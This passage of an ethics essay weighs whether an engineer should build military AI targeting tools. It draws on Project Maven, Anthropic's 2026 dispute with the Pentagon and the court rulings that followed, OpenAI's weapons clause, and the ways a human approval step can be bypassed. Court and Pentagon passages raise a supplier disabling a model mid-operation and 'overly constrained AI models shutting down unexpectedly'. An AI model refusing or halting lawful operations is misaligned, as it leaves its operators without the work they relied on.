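| Careless replacement | 10% | 30% | 0% | 31 | 38 |
| Fairly careful replacement | 10% | 30% | 20% | 31 | 32.6 |
| She has rare skills | 60% | 30% | 0% | 31 | 28 |
| She has no influence | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 38 |

Joining prevents seven wrong strikes on average if her replacement would be careless, but fewer than two if he would be nearly as careful as she is. Refusing does more good than joining if her skills are so rare that the post would probably stay empty. Refusing also does slightly more good if she would have no influence, even though the company would almost certainly find someone else.

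Setting a condition can work better than either joining without one or refusing. Suppose she will join only if the customer first agrees in writing to the better approval step, and the chance of that is again 30%. If the customer agrees, the army makes 10 wrong strikes. If it doesn't, she refuses, and the expected number is 38. The average is 29.6, lower than if she had joined without a condition, because she no longer helps to finish a tool she cannot improve. But if there is an even chance that the army drops the better step straight after delivery, the average rises to 34.1, and the condition loses more than half its advantage over refusing.

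These figures are invented, and they hold only if the war is just, because strikes on real launchers would also be wrong in an unjust war. An engineer who wants the job is also likely to overestimate her influence. Before she signs, she could ask her future manager when an engineer's objection last changed the product, and how.

### Google and Project Maven

When one person refuses the work, someone else usually takes the job, but thousands of people objecting together can have more effect. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

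Palantir took over, and Maven grew into the system that American forces used against Iran. The protest may have delayed the project, but nobody has good evidence on whether the delay led to deaths, as a member of the Maven team claimed about Kabul, or prevented them in places like Somalia.

Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Anyone who joined Google in 2019 because of the promise was relying on a policy that the company could change without asking them. The protesters did keep their own work out of the project's later growth, which has some moral value on Williams's view, but it is much harder to show that they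 changed what the American military could do.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026, Anthropic itself set conditions on military use of Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The Pentagon had asked the company in autumn 2025 to replace its usage limits with terms allowing the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

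Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the final refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He did not argue that machines must never decide to kill, and wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable and the Pentagon had not accepted.

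An objection based on unreliability weakens as the technology improves, so an engineer who accepts the argument from dignity would want a condition that Anthropic did not ask for. The company's condition also did not restrict decision support. Claude was already helping commanders list and rank targets in Maven, and the condition did not cover how long officers looked at those targets or how old their data was. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the condition, it would not have protected the school in Minab, which American forces hit two days later after people had approved the target.

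### Why the Pentagon demanded lawful-use terms

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include lawful-use terms. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to the terms.

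In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted limits stricter than the law. He also accused it of seeking an approval role in operations and of becoming hostile through the press. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

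The accusation about an approval role came from a meeting in December 2025. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, he had good reason to object, because a commander facing an incoming missile should not have to call a supplier. A company can avoid the problem by writing exceptions into the contract beforehand, such as one for guns that fire only at missiles.

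On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The day before, Amodei had pointed out that the government had never applied this label to an American company. He also noted that Hegseth was threatening to use a law for essential suppliers to force Anthropic to remove its limits, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

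The Pentagon soon replaced Claude. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that the Pentagon was always very likely to find a replacement. Michael also called relying on a single model a mistake and said the Pentagon now wanted several, so the next supplier to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

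### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the two designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that its evidence did not show that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

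On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Washington majority read the second law, from 2018, as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny quotes its reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

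The judges disagreed about how much power a supplier keeps over a model after delivery. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after the Pentagon received them. Lin had unrebutted evidence that the company could not view, change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The appeals majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon needs new versions. Both points are correct, but training the next model to refuse certain tasks is very different from disabling a model in the middle of a battle, because if the company discloses the refusals, the customer can test the new model and turn it down.

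Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

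On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

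If the September ruling stands, a supplier that insists on human approval risks more than losing one contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. An engineer whose employer promises to insist on human approval should ask what the company would do if the Pentagon threatened it with the same designation.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the label. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a ban on using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons among OpenAI's "red lines". The contract language on the same page is narrower. It permits use for all lawful purposes and bans using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

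Under that wording, the ban applies only where some other rule already requires human control. If no law or policy requires a person to control drones that choose their own targets within a marked area, the clause doesn't forbid the Pentagon from using the model to direct them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement but not approval of each target, so the clause doesn't require approval either. The Pentagon could also argue that a model directing drones under a commander's general order is not acting "independently". The clause also covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those that existing rules require a person to approve.

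OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen the contract's limits by changing its policy, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when OpenAI signed it. The published clause only partly supports this. It gives the date of the 2023 directive when it requires testing, but no date for the "Department policy" that requires human control. Even if the whole contract does keep the old rules in force, those rules allow a commander to release a weapon that picks its own targets.

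The company also relies on technical limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has cleared staff working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that loses its link near a jammer, but a model in a data centre could still send targets to a weapon while the link lasts. Like Anthropic's condition, the clause sets no standard for the quality of human approval when the model only proposes targets.

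Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can at least watch for misuse. But the appeals court treated a supplier's influence over how its model works as a security risk, and a company that runs and updates safety software during operations arguably has more influence than Anthropic did. A future secretary who objected to one of OpenAI's safeguards could use the September ruling against the company, which is the situation Henderson described.

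On 2 March, OpenAI announced new contract language on domestic surveillance but left the weapons clause unchanged. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned a few days later. She said AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. She mainly objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails.

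Her resignation drew public attention to the gap between the red line and the contract. It also removed a senior person who cared about that gap from a company that builds robots. Other employees stayed and argued. Clearinghouse's record of the case includes a brief supporting Anthropic, filed by employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Neither resigning nor staying to argue is known to have changed the weapons clause. Resigning makes most sense for someone who has already lost the argument inside the company or would otherwise have to build what she objects to.

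### How an approval step can disappear

An engineer who has secured an approval step still has to consider how long it will last. In the drone-video tool, the step may be a few lines of code that hold back the order to fire until the officer presses "approve". An administrator could switch it off in the settings, or an integration engineer could bypass it by sending the detector's output straight to a munition. Commanders can also weaken the step without changing the software, by allowing officers four seconds per target or telling them to approve nominations in batches of fifty.

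A contract doesn't physically stop any of this. Lin found that Anthropic's usage limits were "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically, and that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing. The parties can also amend a contract or let it expire, and the buyer can replace it with another supplier's. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the agreement, but a company may hesitate to take such a drastic step in wartime over one missing approval.

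Military policy is even easier to change, because the people bound by it often write it. The directive on autonomous weapons is already due for revision. A statute would be harder to change, but Congress has not required human approval of each engagement, and the Geneva conference in November produced no binding rule.

| Where the condition is | How it can go | What would help it last |
|---|---|---|
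| Software setting | An administrator switches it off, or someone bypasses the screen | The weapon itself refuses to fire without a separate approval for each target |
| Contract | The parties amend it, it expires, or the supplier never learns of a breach | Logs that an outside inspector can read, and a duty to report any change |
| Military policy | The department revises or waives it | A statute, with notice to Congress of every waiver |
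| Working practice | Commanders shorten the reviews or approve in batches | A minimum catch rate, tested regularly with planted cases |

The best technical protection is to put the check in the weapon. The munition could require a digital signature that only the officer's personal key can produce, and accept each signature for just one target. A detector's output would then be useless without an officer. The army could still replace the munition's electronics, but that would take time and leave traces, whereas a setting can be changed in an afternoon. The check would not suit a gun like the Phalanx, so the contract should list the weapons it exempts.

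A lock can't make the officer look carefully, and a log is useful only if somebody reads it, preferably someone outside both the company and the unit, such as a military inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee. The engineer can also protect herself by getting her employer to promise in writing to tell her if anyone removes the approval step, and to let her move to other work if that happens. She will often have some warning, such as a request to count silence as approval or to add an "approve all" button, since either change would begin to remove the step.

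### Whether private firms should set limits for an elected government

Joel Thayer, an attorney at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the people most accountable to voters should set the terms of war, not profit-seeking companies.

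This objection is serious, and people who welcome Anthropic's limits might hate another company's. For example, a chief executive with investments in China might forbid the use of his software to defend Taiwan. If a few companies make the best models, their shared conditions could amount to a defence policy that nobody elected them to make. Soldiers who have trained with a tool may also die if the supplier withdraws it during a battle.

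But a condition stated openly does not give a company a veto. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms and could buy from another company, as it did. Amodei accepted that the department could choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another provider. Voters' authority over the armed forces does not entitle them to any particular engineer's labour, just as it does not oblige every citizen to enlist in peacetime. A condition that one of the army's own officers must approve each strike gives the company even less power, because the officer answers to his commanders and through them to the elected government.

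Contract terms that allow any lawful use leave most decisions about autonomous weapons to the defence department, because Congress has passed few rules on them. The department can revise its own policy without a vote and keep much of what it does secret. Someone who cares about democratic control therefore has good reason to want Congress to decide whether a person must approve each strike. Until Congress does, a supplier that publicly states what it won't allow its software to do gives voters and legislators a specific position to debate.

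Thayer's objection is strongest against hidden or sudden control. An engineer who secretly builds in a switch to disable the tool makes a decision that belongs to the government, and may kill soldiers who trusted her work. If she learns after delivery that the army has removed the approval step, she can stop improving the software, tell her employer why, and report any unlawful use to an inspector general or Congress.
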